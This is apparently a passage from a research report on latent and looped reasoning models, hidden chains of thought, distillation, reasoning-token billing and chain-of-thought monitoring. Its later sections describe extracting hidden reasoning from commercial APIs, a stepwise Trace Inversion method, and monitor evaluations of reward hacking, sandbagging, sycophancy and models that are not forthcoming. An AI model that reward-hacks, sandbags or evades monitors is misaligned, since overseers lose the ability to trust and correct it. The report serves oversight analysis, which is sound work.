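| Staged training with pause tokens | 24.1% (2.2) | 100.0% (3.0) | 96.6% (8.2) |
| Staged training with neither | 21.6% (2.3) | 99.9% (3.0) | 95.5% (8.2) |

In mathematics, Coconut used about a third as many tokens as written reasoning but scored 8.8 percentage points lower. On ProsQA, a set of logic problems, it scored 19.5 points higher with 71% fewer tokens. Most of that gain came from the staged training, since models trained the same way without continuous thoughts did almost as well. Hao and colleagues accept that computing capacity may not have been what limited the models on these problems. Continuous thoughts mattered more in mathematics, where Coconut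 beat the pause-token version by ten points.

Hao and colleagues explain the ProsQA result differently, arguing that continuous thoughts let the model keep several paths open. They made the model switch to words after a continuous thought and measured the probabilities it gave to possible next steps. In one puzzle, it first gave the highest probability, 0.33, to a step on one branch. After another thought, it gave 0.87 to a step on a different branch. The model with written reasoning reached a dead end on the same puzzle and then produced a link that did not exist. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, in which choosing a written token commits the model to one path, allowing precise calculation but risking an early wrong turn. This would fit Coconut's weaker score in mathematics, although the 95.5% for a model with no thoughts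 at all suggests that ProsQA is a poor test of whether keeping several paths open helps.

Coconut also has drawbacks that the token counts don't measure. Without the staged training, it scored only 14.4% on GSM8k, less than the model that gave answers alone, so it still needed written solutions to learn from. Training is also slow because each continuous thought depends on the one before it. A solution with *n* thoughts needs *n* + 1 passes in sequence, while a standard model can learn from all the tokens of a written solution in parallel.

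The thoughts were partly readable. When the researchers converted the first thought in a mathematics problem into words, they often found numbers that the calculation needed later. This is encouraging for monitoring, but the problems were short and the model was very small.

### Looped models that match larger ones

Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, on 800 billion tokens that included a large share of code and mathematics. Huginn has eight distinct layers, four of which form a block that repeats. With 32 loops, the data pass through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. Two earlier attempts failed. In one, the activations became the same for every token. In the other, the model learned to ignore the results of its earlier loops and did no better with 32 loops than with one. Training succeeded after the team changed how the layers rescale their activations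 and lowered the learning rate.

The extra loops improved Huginn's results. When it also wrote out its reasoning, Huginn solved 34.8% of the GSM8k problems with 32 loops and none with one. OLMo-7B-0724, an open model with twice as many parameters, solved 28.9%. Easier tasks needed fewer loops. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, Huginn came close to its best score with eight. Huginn can also stop looping once the result has almost stopped changing. With this method, it used an average of 3.5 more loops on moral scenarios than on school mathematics. Stopping early barely lowered its score in a conversation test, from 5.63 to 5.56.

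However, Huginn takes a lot of computation to run. Its looped block has about 1.5 billion parameters, and using them 32 times takes as much computation as using 48 billion once. Geiping and colleagues compare running the model to running a standard model with 50 billion parameters, which takes about seven times as much computation as OLMo-7B-0724. They estimate that training it takes nearly the same computation per token as training a 32-billion-parameter model.

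Multiplying that size by the number of training tokens gives a rough measure of total training computation. By this measure, training OLMo 2, a newer model with seven billion parameters and four trillion training tokens, took only about 9% more computation than training Huginn. OLMo 2 solved 61.9% of the GSM8k problems and scored 60.6% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 31.4% on MMLU for Huginn. Part of the difference may come from the data, since Geiping and colleagues could do only one full training run and could not compare data mixtures.

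A version of Huginn trained to run its block only once solved 1.8% of the GSM8k problems after 180 billion tokens, compared with 9.0% for the looped version at the same stage. This shows that looping improves a model of a given size. But the looped version made 132 layer passes per token and the other made eight, so the result doesn't show that looping is efficient.

*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) tested Huginn on GSM8k with an instruction that suppressed written reasoning, and found that adding loops could not make up for the missing reasoning. When the model could reason in writing, it answered 24.9% of the problems correctly under strict scoring and 38.1% under lenient scoring, well above its results without written reasoning. The researchers also examined its activations during arithmetic and found little evidence of an orderly hidden chain of thought, though they did not rule one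 out.

The Ouro models, described in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), learned from far more data, 7.7 trillion tokens. They have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and run four loops. According to the paper, they match standard models of up to 12 billion parameters on a wide range of tests, and controlled experiments suggest that their advantage lies in using knowledge rather than storing it. They save a lot of memory but much less computation, because four loops of a model with 2.6 billion parameters can take as much computation as one pass through a model with 10.4 billion.

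### Comparisons at equal computing power

To test whether looping is efficient, researchers have to give looped and standard models the same amount of computation. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) did this in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, with 116 training runs on educational web text. Every model made 20 layer passes per token. The standard model had 20 separate layers, while the looped models had two layers at each end and a shared block between them that ran two, four or eight times. Models with more loops therefore had fewer weights but used almost exactly the same computation per token.

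The researchers fitted one formula to all the runs:

*Loss* = *E* + *A*(*N*ₒ + *r*^φ *N*ᵣ)^−α + *B D*^−β

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. *N*ₒ is the number of parameters that run once, *N*ᵣ the number in the looped block, *r* the number of loops, and *D* the number of training tokens. *E*, *A*, *B*, α and β are constants that the researchers estimated from the runs. The exponent φ measures how much looping helps. Running a block again would be as good as adding a new block of the same size if φ were 1, and useless if φ were 0. The researchers estimated φ at 0.46, with a 95% interval of 0.41 to 0.53.

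In the worked example, an 8-layer block looped four times would then predict about as well as 8 × 4^0.46, or about 15, ordinary layers. With the 8 unlooped layers added, the model stores 16 layers, predicts about as well as a standard model with 23, and takes as much compute to run as one with 40. With eight loops, it would predict only as well as a standard model with about 29 layers but take as much compute as one with 72. In an example from Schwethelm and colleagues' own fit, a looped model with 410 million parameters performs like a standard one with 580 million but takes as much compute to train as one with a billion.

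The looped models had higher loss than the standard one at every budget, and the gap grew with the number of loops. With four loops, the gap was 0.05 to 0.08 nats. A gap of 0.06 nats means the standard model gives the correct next token about 6% more probability on average. The gap was still 0.061 nats in a run with about 20 times the largest budget in the main experiment.

Better designs can narrow the gap. When the researchers added hyperconnections, which carry information between loops along parallel channels, φ rose to 0.65, and the model with two loops matched or beat the standard one at some budgets. They did not add hyperconnections to the standard model, though they expect that doing so would have made only a modest difference. Updating the weights using only the last few loops, a common shortcut that Geiping and colleagues also used, lowered the loss at a given budget by allowing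 more training data. However, φ fell to 0.38, and the best model became wider and needed more compute to run.

*Truncate or Not?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from its own formula. If a developer gives each loop its own weights in a looped model trained through all its loops, the model's effective size increases and the main compute requirement stays the same. According to the paper, this holds within its formula, and no experiment has confirmed it for unlimited depth.

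The evidence on reasoning is more favourable to looping. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) looped a 4-layer model up to 12 times and compared it with models of the same depth built from separate layers. On simple reasoning tasks, adding depth by looping raised accuracy 1.19 times as fast as adding new layers. According to Schwethelm and colleagues, earlier comparisons at equal computation found that looped models are worse at prediction and factual recall but match or beat other models on reasoning. Their own models showed no consistent difference on mathematics and reasoning tasks, so they leave that question open.

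Developers with a fixed amount of memory also have a better case for looping. *Parcae* (2026) found that, with the number of parameters held constant, the best way to use more training computation was to increase the loops and the data together. A company that wants a model to fit on a phone faces roughly this choice. But each loop adds computation to every later answer, and *Parcae* found that the benefit of adding loops to a finished model levels off. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) reports that time per token and cache size both grow with the number of loops, which can make heavily looped models impractical on small devices.

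The clearest result in favour of looping at equal computing power comes from mixture-of-experts models, which divide some layers into many parts and use only a few of them for each token. *SMELT* (2026) compared looped and standard versions with 200 million parameters. The best looped version, which ran half of its 12 layers twice for a total of 18 layer passes, beat the best standard version on all three measures. The paper suggests that this works because the shared layers learn from each pass. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) cites another looped mixture-of-experts model whose savings grew with scale, but that model's data and architecture are proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment.

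### The claim of 50% to 90% savings

Kahn (2026) cited a much larger saving in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future ...*, writing that studies had shown looped transformers matching standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. He did not name the studies, and the experiments on general language models described here don't support the figure. In the example from Schwethelm and colleagues, the looped model needed 72% more training computation than a standard model of equal quality.

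The range fits savings in parameters much better. Huginn has 50% fewer parameters than OLMo-7B-0724, and the larger Ouro model has 78% fewer than a standard model with 12 billion. Coconut's reductions in generated tokens, 67% on GSM8k and 90% on ProntoQA, also fit the range, but Coconut isn't a looped transformer, and it lost accuracy on GSM8k.

The figure may hold in narrower cases. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* reports that recursive reasoning models, which are closely related to looped transformers, have matched leading models of their time on reasoning tasks with far fewer parameters and far less training computation. It also finds that an earlier study of looped language models did not show any advantage over standard ones when developers can choose the best model size and amount of data for their budget.

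### From small models to frontier models

The largest looped model in these experiments has 3.5 billion parameters, while the top bracket on the European Union's documentation form starts at one trillion. Results for larger models might differ in either direction. The gap Schwethelm and colleagues measured stopped shrinking at their largest budgets, which suggests looping would remain inefficient, but the proprietary mixture-of-experts result suggests the opposite.

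The experiments also provide little evidence about the reduction in computation that would matter most to a company selling a reasoning model. In the worked example, looping reduces computation only because the model writes 300 tokens instead of 1,000. To test this, researchers would need to train two large models to reason at length, one looped and one not, and compare the computation each uses to reach the same accuracy. Schwethelm and colleagues instead measured how well models predict web text, and the written solutions in the Coconut experiments were short, averaging 25 tokens in mathematics and fewer than 100 in logic.

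The memory saved by looping may also matter less in a data centre than on a phone. A data centre can serve many customers at once from one copy of the weights, but it needs a separate cache for each conversation, and looping doesn't reduce the cache for a given number of layer passes and tokens.

OpenAI's reported use of recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra suggests that the company found some benefit at a much larger scale, but it doesn't show how large the benefit was. The companies that could run the decisive comparison have commercial reasons to keep the results private. Withholding them makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the benefits of illegible computation justify weaker oversight.

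Developers can also save computation without making a model's reasoning harder to follow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues analysed a mixture-of-experts design with 91 billion parameters that uses 11 billion for each token. Their automatic calculator gave it an opaque serial depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, a standard model that uses a similar number of parameters per token. The experts alone don't explain the lower figure, because the design also had only 28 layers. Still, the result shows that a large model can run with fairly little computation per token and without long stretches of unwritten reasoning.

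### Models built to be readable

Other researchers have instead tried to make the computation inside a model easier to understand. In a standard transformer, most weights are not zero, and a single weight can take part in many unrelated calculations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained models in which most weights had to be exactly zero, which leaves far fewer connections to trace.

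For each of several simple tasks, the researchers removed parts of a model until only the smallest set that could still do the task remained. They call this set a circuit. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in standard models that predicted text about equally well. When the researchers instead removed only the circuit, performance on the task dropped sharply, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

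This comparison holds prediction quality constant, but not cost. A sparse model has fewer working connections than a standard model of the same size, so it generally has to be larger to predict as well. Ordinary AI chips are designed to multiply full tables of numbers, so scattered zeros do little to speed them up. A developer would therefore pay for the extra size and save little from the zeros.

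A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), tested whether people could explain individual weights in addition to circuits. The researchers examined a sparse model trained on computer code, a sparse and a standard model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a standard model with 70 million parameters. They could explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models, far more than in the standard ones. Weights of zero need no explanation, so the zeros and the explained weights together make up a large share of each sparse model. The researchers also warn that an explanation based on one kind of text can be incomplete, because the same weight may do something else on another kind.

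All these models are tiny compared with commercial ones, and the circuits that OpenAI's researchers traced performed simple tasks. The researchers also tried a method that would let a developer keep its existing model. They trained a sparse model alongside a standard one, with "bridges" that translate activations from one model into the other, so that data could pass through a mixture of sparse and standard layers and still produce good predictions. A developer could then keep selling the efficient standard model and study the readable sparse one, but it would learn only about the computations that the bridges translate accurately.

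## What secrecy does to competitors, customers and prices

Hiding a model's reasoning doesn't change the model, so any effect on capability or cost must come from how competitors, customers and researchers respond to seeing less.

### What developers showed in late 2026

In the second half of 2026, most of the large American developers withheld the raw chain of thought and offered customers a summary. OpenAI provides the summary only on request, and customers may have to verify their organisation to get one from its latest models. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, newer Claude models return an empty reasoning field by default. Customers who ask for text get a summary written by a different model, and those who try to get the model to include its reasoning in the answer may get a refusal.

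Google offers summaries of Gemini's reasoning, and SpaceXSI's *Reasoning* describes the same arrangement for grok-4.7. Meta's *Chat completion* describes its model Muse Spark as thinking internally, and Meta also rejects requests for token probabilities. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, is the exception. Its *Thinking Mode* describes an interface that returns the chain of thought alongside the answer, and in 2025 DeepSeek told customers they could "view, display, and distill" the chain of thought.

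| Developer | Reasoning text a customer can get | Encrypted reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Summary, on request | Yes |
| Anthropic | Summary, on request for newer models | Yes |
| Google (Gemini 2.5 and 3) | Summary, on request | Yes |
| SpaceXSI (grok-4.7) | Summary | Yes |
| Meta (Muse Spark) | Summary, on request | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Raw text | Not needed |

Some of these companies used to show more. Anthropic switched from full text to summaries with the Claude 4 models, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). The software company Box listed Grok 3 Mini, which xAI released in April 2025, as a model with accessible raw traces. A few customers may still get more than the rest. The blogger Patrick McCanna writes in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic* that Anthropic provides the full text under an enterprise agreement,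 though no setting in its ordinary interface returns it.

The summaries leave out a lot. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) calculated from billed token counts that GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning was typically 4.2 times as long as its summary. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) describes recovering hidden reasoning from commercial models and reports a ratio of about five for Claude. One summary in that study covered only the closing remarks about how to format the answer and contained no mathematics.

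### What a copied trace is worth

To distil a reasoning model (the teacher), a competitor sends it thousands of questions, saves the replies, and trains another model (the student) to predict them one token at a time. For each token, the training program computes −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote, and then adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total. If a saved reply contains only a final answer, such as "95", the student has just a token or two to learn from, and they don't show the method. A reasoning trace of several thousand tokens includes every step the teacher wrote down.

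*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) measured the difference on small student models. The table gives the percentage of problems they solved on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, and on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The rewritten traces are ones the developer has altered, as a defence, to make them poor training material.

| Student | GSM8K: full / rewritten / answers only | MATH: full / rewritten / answers only |
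|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1 / 5.9 / 4.2 | 8.2 / 5.3 / 6.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7 / 8.6 / 5.2 | 15.4 / 8.2 / 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9 / 13.6 / 6.1 | 44.2 / 13.7 / 10.4 |

These gaps probably overstate how much a student model learns from a trace. A student trained on answers alone may stop writing out its own working, which would make it perform worse than it did before training. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on another model's answers, its score on MATH500, a selection of competition problems, fell from 71.2% to 61.0%. Commercial models also tend to explain their answers, so a real imitator would have more than bare answers to train on.

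The gap was smaller for models that carry out tasks on websites, perhaps because the student can also learn from the teacher's actions. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), students completed 41.5% of tasks after training with full traces and 33.6% after training without any. Truncated traces gave worse results than no traces, with 31.0% for those cut off at 500 characters and 26.8% for those cut off at 250. The researchers think the students learned to stop mid-thought. A good summary differs from a truncated trace, but the result shows that a little reasoning text doesn't always help an imitator.

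The rewriting results suggest that a developer could publish altered traces instead of hiding them. This would be a doubtful improvement for overseers, because nobody outside the company could tell what the rewriting had changed. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) proposes a way of rewriting traces that is meant to keep the information for human readers while making the text less useful for training.

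### Making up the missing reasoning

Imitators don't need the original trace if they can write a passable substitute. Zhang and colleagues call their method Trace Inversion:

1. Collect questions, full traces and answers from an open reasoning model.
2. Have another model shorten those traces into summaries that resemble the closed model's.
3. Train an inversion model to reconstruct a full trace from the question, summary and answer.
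4. Give the inversion model the closed model's summaries and answers to new questions.
5. Train the student on the reconstructed traces, followed by the closed model's answers.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 52.4% on MATH500 after training on traces reconstructed from GPT-5.4 mini's output, and 16.4% after training on the summaries and answers alone. The inversion model that reconstructed the traces had learned from DeepSeek's R1, a strong reasoning model with public traces, so some of the benefit may have come from R1 rather than GPT-5.4 mini. Another test is evidence against that explanation. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 31.6% on JEEBench, a set of problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, after training on traces from an inversion model that had learned from a weak 1.5-billion-parameter model. It scored 19.7% after training on the weak model's own traces.

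Withholding the summary as well gives a developer little extra protection, at least by Zhang and colleagues' rough measure. They used an inversion model trained on the weak model to reconstruct R1's traces, and could compare the reconstructions with the originals. Token overlap was 52.8 out of 100 when the inversion model was given summaries and 49.0 when it was given only questions and answers. The researchers suspect that this measure understates how much summaries help, because summaries make the individual steps more coherent.

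A reconstructed trace is of no use to an overseer because it need not match what the closed model did. Zhang and colleagues need it only to be consistent with the answer and useful for training. A monitor looking for signs of deception would be reading text that another model made up. When a developer hides the raw text, imitators can therefore replace at least part of what they lose, but evaluators cannot.

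Wang (2026) makes a bolder claim in *TraceForge*, that invented reasoning can teach a student model better than the teacher's own reasoning. Wang trained a generator to write reasoning in the style of the Qwen models from a question and an answer, and a critic to pick out the most convincing attempts. Wang then trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a model with 9 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples each and evaluated them on two programming tests.

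| Reasoning from | Answers from | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5 | 64.6% | 52.4% |
| Wang's generator | Claude Fable 5 | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Wang's generator | GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.2% | 60.1% |
| Trace Inversion | GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.7% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.8-Max | 47.0% | 24.6% |

The evidence for the headline result is weak. HumanEval+ has 164 problems, so the 3.7-point lead is six problems in a single training run. The student trained on Fable 5's reasoning scored 66.5% partway through training, then 33.5%, then 64.6%, and swings that large could easily hide or create that gap. Wang also uses the paper to promote a data service based on the method. Since Anthropic's interface returns only summaries of Fable 5's reasoning, the "real" traces in the first row may have been summaries.

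Wang's results are more useful as a check on Trace Inversion. When Wang tried it, the resulting student model repeated itself and could hardly program, so an imitator can't count on synthetic reasoning to work on the first try.

### Accusations of large-scale copying

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. It alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. A later Anthropic help page, *Preserved thinking*, also describes distillers as working on an industrial scale with thousands of fake accounts.

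The evidence for those numbers is mostly account records that Anthropic holds, so outsiders can't check how many accounts there were, who controlled them, or how much the exchanges improved anyone's model. Independent researchers have confirmed narrower claims. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* shows that people could extract hidden reasoning despite the encryption, and Wang's training examples came from a public collection of Fable 5 coding sessions, so saved output from closed models does circulate. Wang also repeats a belief that Qwen3.5 was trained on a lot of text from Claude models, but offers no evidence except that this is "widely said".

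Anthropic has since stopped new accounts on several recent models from editing the earlier part of a conversation and then sending back the encrypted reasoning that followed it, because such edits could make Claude print the reasoning. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the restriction applies to all accounts. OpenAI discards encrypted reasoning when a customer moves a conversation to a weaker model or another model family, and calls this a safeguard against distillation.

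These defences cause some problems for ordinary customers. Software that shortens or reorganises old messages may now trigger errors. Dropping the affected reasoning avoids them, but Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase the number of output tokens, which customers pay for. Customers who switch to another company's model mid-task also cannot carry over the encrypted reasoning.

Hiding traces therefore seems to delay copying and make it more expensive, but not prevent it. An imitator has to train extra models, pay for more failed attempts or look for a flaw in the interface. But all the student models in these experiments with known sizes and scores have 9 billion parameters or fewer, and most of the tests are short math or programming problems. Nobody has publicly shown that reconstructed traces would let a competitor match a frontier model.

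### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months. This is the best available hint of how long secrecy protects a lead, but it measures the whole lag, not just the part that secrecy causes.

Suppose being ahead earns a developer an extra *m* dollars a month. Secrecy is worth *m* × (*L*ₛ − *L*ₒ), where *L*ₛ is competitors' lag in months if the developer keeps its methods secret and *L*ₒ is their lag if it publishes them. Epoch AI's estimate corresponds to *L*ₛ. Nobody has measured *L*ₒ, but it can't be zero, because a competitor with the full recipe would still have to gather data, train the model and test it. If that took three months, secrecy would add only one month to the lead.

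Several other things affect the lag. Closed developers may have more computing power, which would keep them ahead even if they published everything. If they hold back a finished model for three months, their lead is longer than public comparisons show. Open-weight developers may tune their models to do well on popular tests, which makes the lag look shorter than customers find it in practice. Some open-weight models may have caught up by distilling closed ones, in which case the four-month lag partly reflects how much developers can learn from a closed model despite its secrecy. Open-weight developers can also withhold their data and methods, so comparing their models with closed ones only partly compares openness with secrecy.

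Even so, four months is short compared with patent protection, which weakens the argument that a developer needs secrecy to earn back its investment. A developer that releases a better model every few months might still consider four months enough.

In theory, secrecy raises prices while the developer's lead lasts. Once a comparable open-weight model exists, any company with suitable chips can sell access to it, and competition should push the price towards the cost of running it. There is little direct evidence of this effect, partly because list prices are a poor guide to costs. LiteLLM's *Day 0 support* reports that Meta sells Muse Spark 1.3 at a standard rate of $4.25 per million output tokens and at a "contributor" rate of $0.20. The model is equally secret at both prices, and the standard rate comes with a much higher limit on requests per minute. Someone who compared only the standard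 rate with an open competitor's price could mistake Meta's commercial strategy for the effect of secrecy.

### Paying for text nobody can read

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google charge the same rate for hidden reasoning as for visible answers. Customers get a count of the reasoning tokens but not the tokens themselves.

For example, suppose that a company sends Muse Spark 1.3 10,000 requests in a month. Each prompt has 2,000 tokens and each visible answer 500, and the model reasons for 4,000 tokens in between. At the standard rates, and without any discount for repeated prompts, the invoice looks like this:

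| Item | Tokens | Price per million | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 20 million | $1.25 | $25.00 |
| Visible answers | 5 million | $4.25 | $21.25 |
| Hidden reasoning | 40 million | $4.25 | $170.00 |
| Total | 65 million | | $216.25 |

The company can check the first two lines of the bill by counting, but it has to trust the third, the charge for reasoning, which makes up 79% of the total. If a software error inflated the reasoning count by 20%, the total would rise by $34 to $250.25, and the prompts and answers would look the same.

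OpenAI warns that if a request reaches its token limit while the model is still reasoning, the customer pays for the hidden reasoning tokens but may get no answer. It recommends leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens when starting out. A lower limit reduces the maximum cost of each request, but makes it more likely that the customer will pay without getting an answer.

The most reliable check is to run the raw text through the developer's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and count the result. DeepSeek's customers can do that. For hidden reasoning, researchers have proposed methods that require less disclosure:

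- *CoIn* (Sun and colleagues, 2025) needs the provider's cooperation. The provider computes a fingerprint of each hidden token and combines the fingerprints into a hash tree, a structure that makes later changes detectable. An independent auditor can then verify the count and sample parts of the tree to see whether the tokens are relevant to the question and answer, without reading the whole trace.
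- *PALACE* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) needs nothing from the provider. It estimates how many reasoning tokens a question should have required by looking at the question and the answer, and the customer compares that estimate with the bill.

*CoIn* works only if providers agree to it, and a provider with something to hide has reason to refuse. *PALACE* can only show that a bill looks too high. If its error on a typical request were 50% and the errors were independent and unbiased, the average error over 100 requests would be about 50 / √100 = 5%, small enough to detect an overcharge of 20%. But if the estimates were based on a provider's own inflated counts, the inflation would look normal. An honest provider whose new model reasons at greater length would also appear to be overcharging.

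Seeing the output text doesn't fully protect customers from being overcharged, because a tokenizer can often split the same words in more than one way. Velasco and colleagues (2025) show in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* that a provider could exploit this to report more tokens than its model produced. They argue that charging by the character would remove the incentive to do so.

None of this research shows that any large provider overcharges. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, the recovered text for 18 mathematics problems with Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 with GPT-5.6 Sol was within 5% of the length the provider reported, which is a little evidence of honest counting. However, the researchers kept only the traces that fell within that 5%, so the result can't show how often the counts were wrong.

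### What other researchers lose

Secrecy could plausibly slow the whole field, but there is little evidence that it does. Nobody seems to have measured how much work AI developers repeat because their competitors don't publish, and it would be difficult to measure because the repeated work is mostly secret.

Reasoning models provide one example. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 without its reasoning traces or a usable account of its training. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 with its weights and a paper on its training. DeepSeek had to duplicate some of OpenAI's work, but the delay was only about four months. Defenders of secrecy could also cite this example, arguing that OpenAI's head start gave it a reason to do the work in the first place.

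Other researchers then built on R1, whose reasoning they could see. Zhang and colleagues took their questions from OpenThoughts-114k, a public collection of problems with R1's reasoning, and used R1 to measure how closely their reconstructed traces matched real ones. For GPT-5.4 mini, they could check only that their imitation summaries resembled OpenAI's in length and style. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* also uses OpenThoughts-114k, along with another public dataset, to test a defence that mainly closed developers would use.

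Much of the public evidence on how reasoning text works comes from R1 and other open models. Only the developers of the closed models that most people use can easily check whether it also holds for those models. This reliance on open models doesn't show that research would have gone faster if OpenAI had published its traces.

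## Experiments on what automated monitors lose

AI companies, outside evaluators and governments already use AI models as monitors, which read what another model does and look for misbehaviour. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, describes their use during training, testing and everyday operation. A monitor can read a model's actions and answers, its chain of thought, or all of these. Researchers can vary what the monitor sees to measure what outsiders lose when a developer withholds the reasoning, and what everyone loses when a model reasons without writing its reasoning down.

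### How to score a monitor

For a paper called "Monitoring Monitorability", OpenAI's researchers built 13 evaluations with 24 test environments between them. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) sorts them into three types:

- Intervention evaluations change something in the model's surroundings, for example by adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can tell why the model's behaviour changed.
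- Process evaluations use problems with few valid solutions, such as a proof that requires certain theorems. Human experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to work out which steps the model took.
- Outcome-property evaluations use behaviour that researchers can check independently. One example is reward hacking, in which a model fools the program that grades its work instead of doing the task. The monitor has to predict whether this happened.

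The tests cover ordinary work as well as cheating, lying, racial or gender bias, and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI scores monitors with a measure called g-mean²:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of misbehaving cases that the monitor flags. TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag. The name comes from the geometric mean of the two rates, √(TPR × TNR), which the formula squares. The table applies the formula to invented monitors that each read 100 misbehaving and 100 harmless cases.

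| Monitor | Misbehaving cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads with some care | 80 | 10 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |
| Flags at random | 50 | 50 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Flags everything | 100 | 100 | 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 × 1 = 0 |

A monitor can score well and still be of little use where misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 sessions contain misbehaviour. The careful monitor would catch 80 of them but raise 9,990 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its warnings would be real. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless sessions, it would raise about 100 false alarms, but its g-mean² would rise only from 0.72 to 0.80.

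Intervention evaluations must adjust for cases where a model would have given the hinted answer without the hint. Suppose a model chooses answer C in 20% of attempts without a hint and in 50% with a hint that points to C. The hint adds 30 percentage points, so it accounts for 0.30 / 0.50 = 60% of the C answers, and nobody should expect a monitor to find the hint's influence in the other 40%. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the intervention version of g-mean² uses this ratio.

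Chance can also produce effects that aren't real. OpenAI's researchers sample each problem 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without it. If the model's true rate is 50% in both cases, the standard error of the difference is about 13 percentage points. The researchers originally kept every problem with a positive difference. If an intervention had no effect on 90 out of 100 problems, that rule would still keep roughly 40 of the 90, far more than the ten with a real effect.

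Guan and colleagues now use 18 of each set of 30 samples to decide whether an effect is large enough to count, and compute the score from the other 12. This prevents the chance results that qualify a problem from also inflating its score. The change removed an apparent decline in monitors' ability to detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, during one of OpenAI's training runs. Late in the run the model hardly sandbagged, so there was little for the monitors to detect. Under the new method, too few problems show an effect for OpenAI to report a score for that part of the run.

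### Reading reasoning and reading actions

In almost every setting OpenAI studied, monitors that read the chain of thought did far better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, had already reported a large advantage in detecting reward hacking in programming tasks. It also reported that GPT-4o could effectively monitor o3-mini, a stronger model. This is encouraging for outside evaluators, who may not have a model as capable as the one they are checking.

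In OpenAI's tests, larger models made better monitors, and reasoning models did better when they reasoned longer. When the monitor was checking o4-mini, extra reasoning raised its score more if it could read o4-mini's chain of thought. An evaluator who sees only actions therefore starts from a lower score and gains less from additional computing time.

OpenAI describes most of the frontier reasoning models it tested as fairly monitorable, and models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. But monitorability varied by behaviour. It was very low on Scruples, which tests whether monitors can see sycophancy in a model's reasoning, so a good average could hide a type of misbehaviour that monitors rarely catch.

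The experiments are less informative for customers than for developers. For o4-mini, OpenAI compared a monitor that saw only the reasoning, one that saw only the actions and answer, and one that saw everything. The comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage of seeing the reasoning would remain if the monitor instead read the summaries that most customers get.

A customer who cannot see a model's reasoning could try questioning the model instead. OpenAI tested follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" on four of its own models, with the original reasoning still in their context. The questions helped monitors, especially when the model had first reasoned only briefly, and repeating them helped further. But monitors improved less when they saw only the follow-up answers than when they also read the new reasoning. OpenAI, which calls these results preliminary, infers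 that the models were not forthcoming in their answers but revealed more in their chains of thought. Customers can ask the same questions but would see only the answers.

Withheld reasoning also limited which models OpenAI could compare with its own. It used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a small DeepSeek model and Kimi K2 Thinking because their full reasoning was available. Anthropic's newer models returned only summaries.

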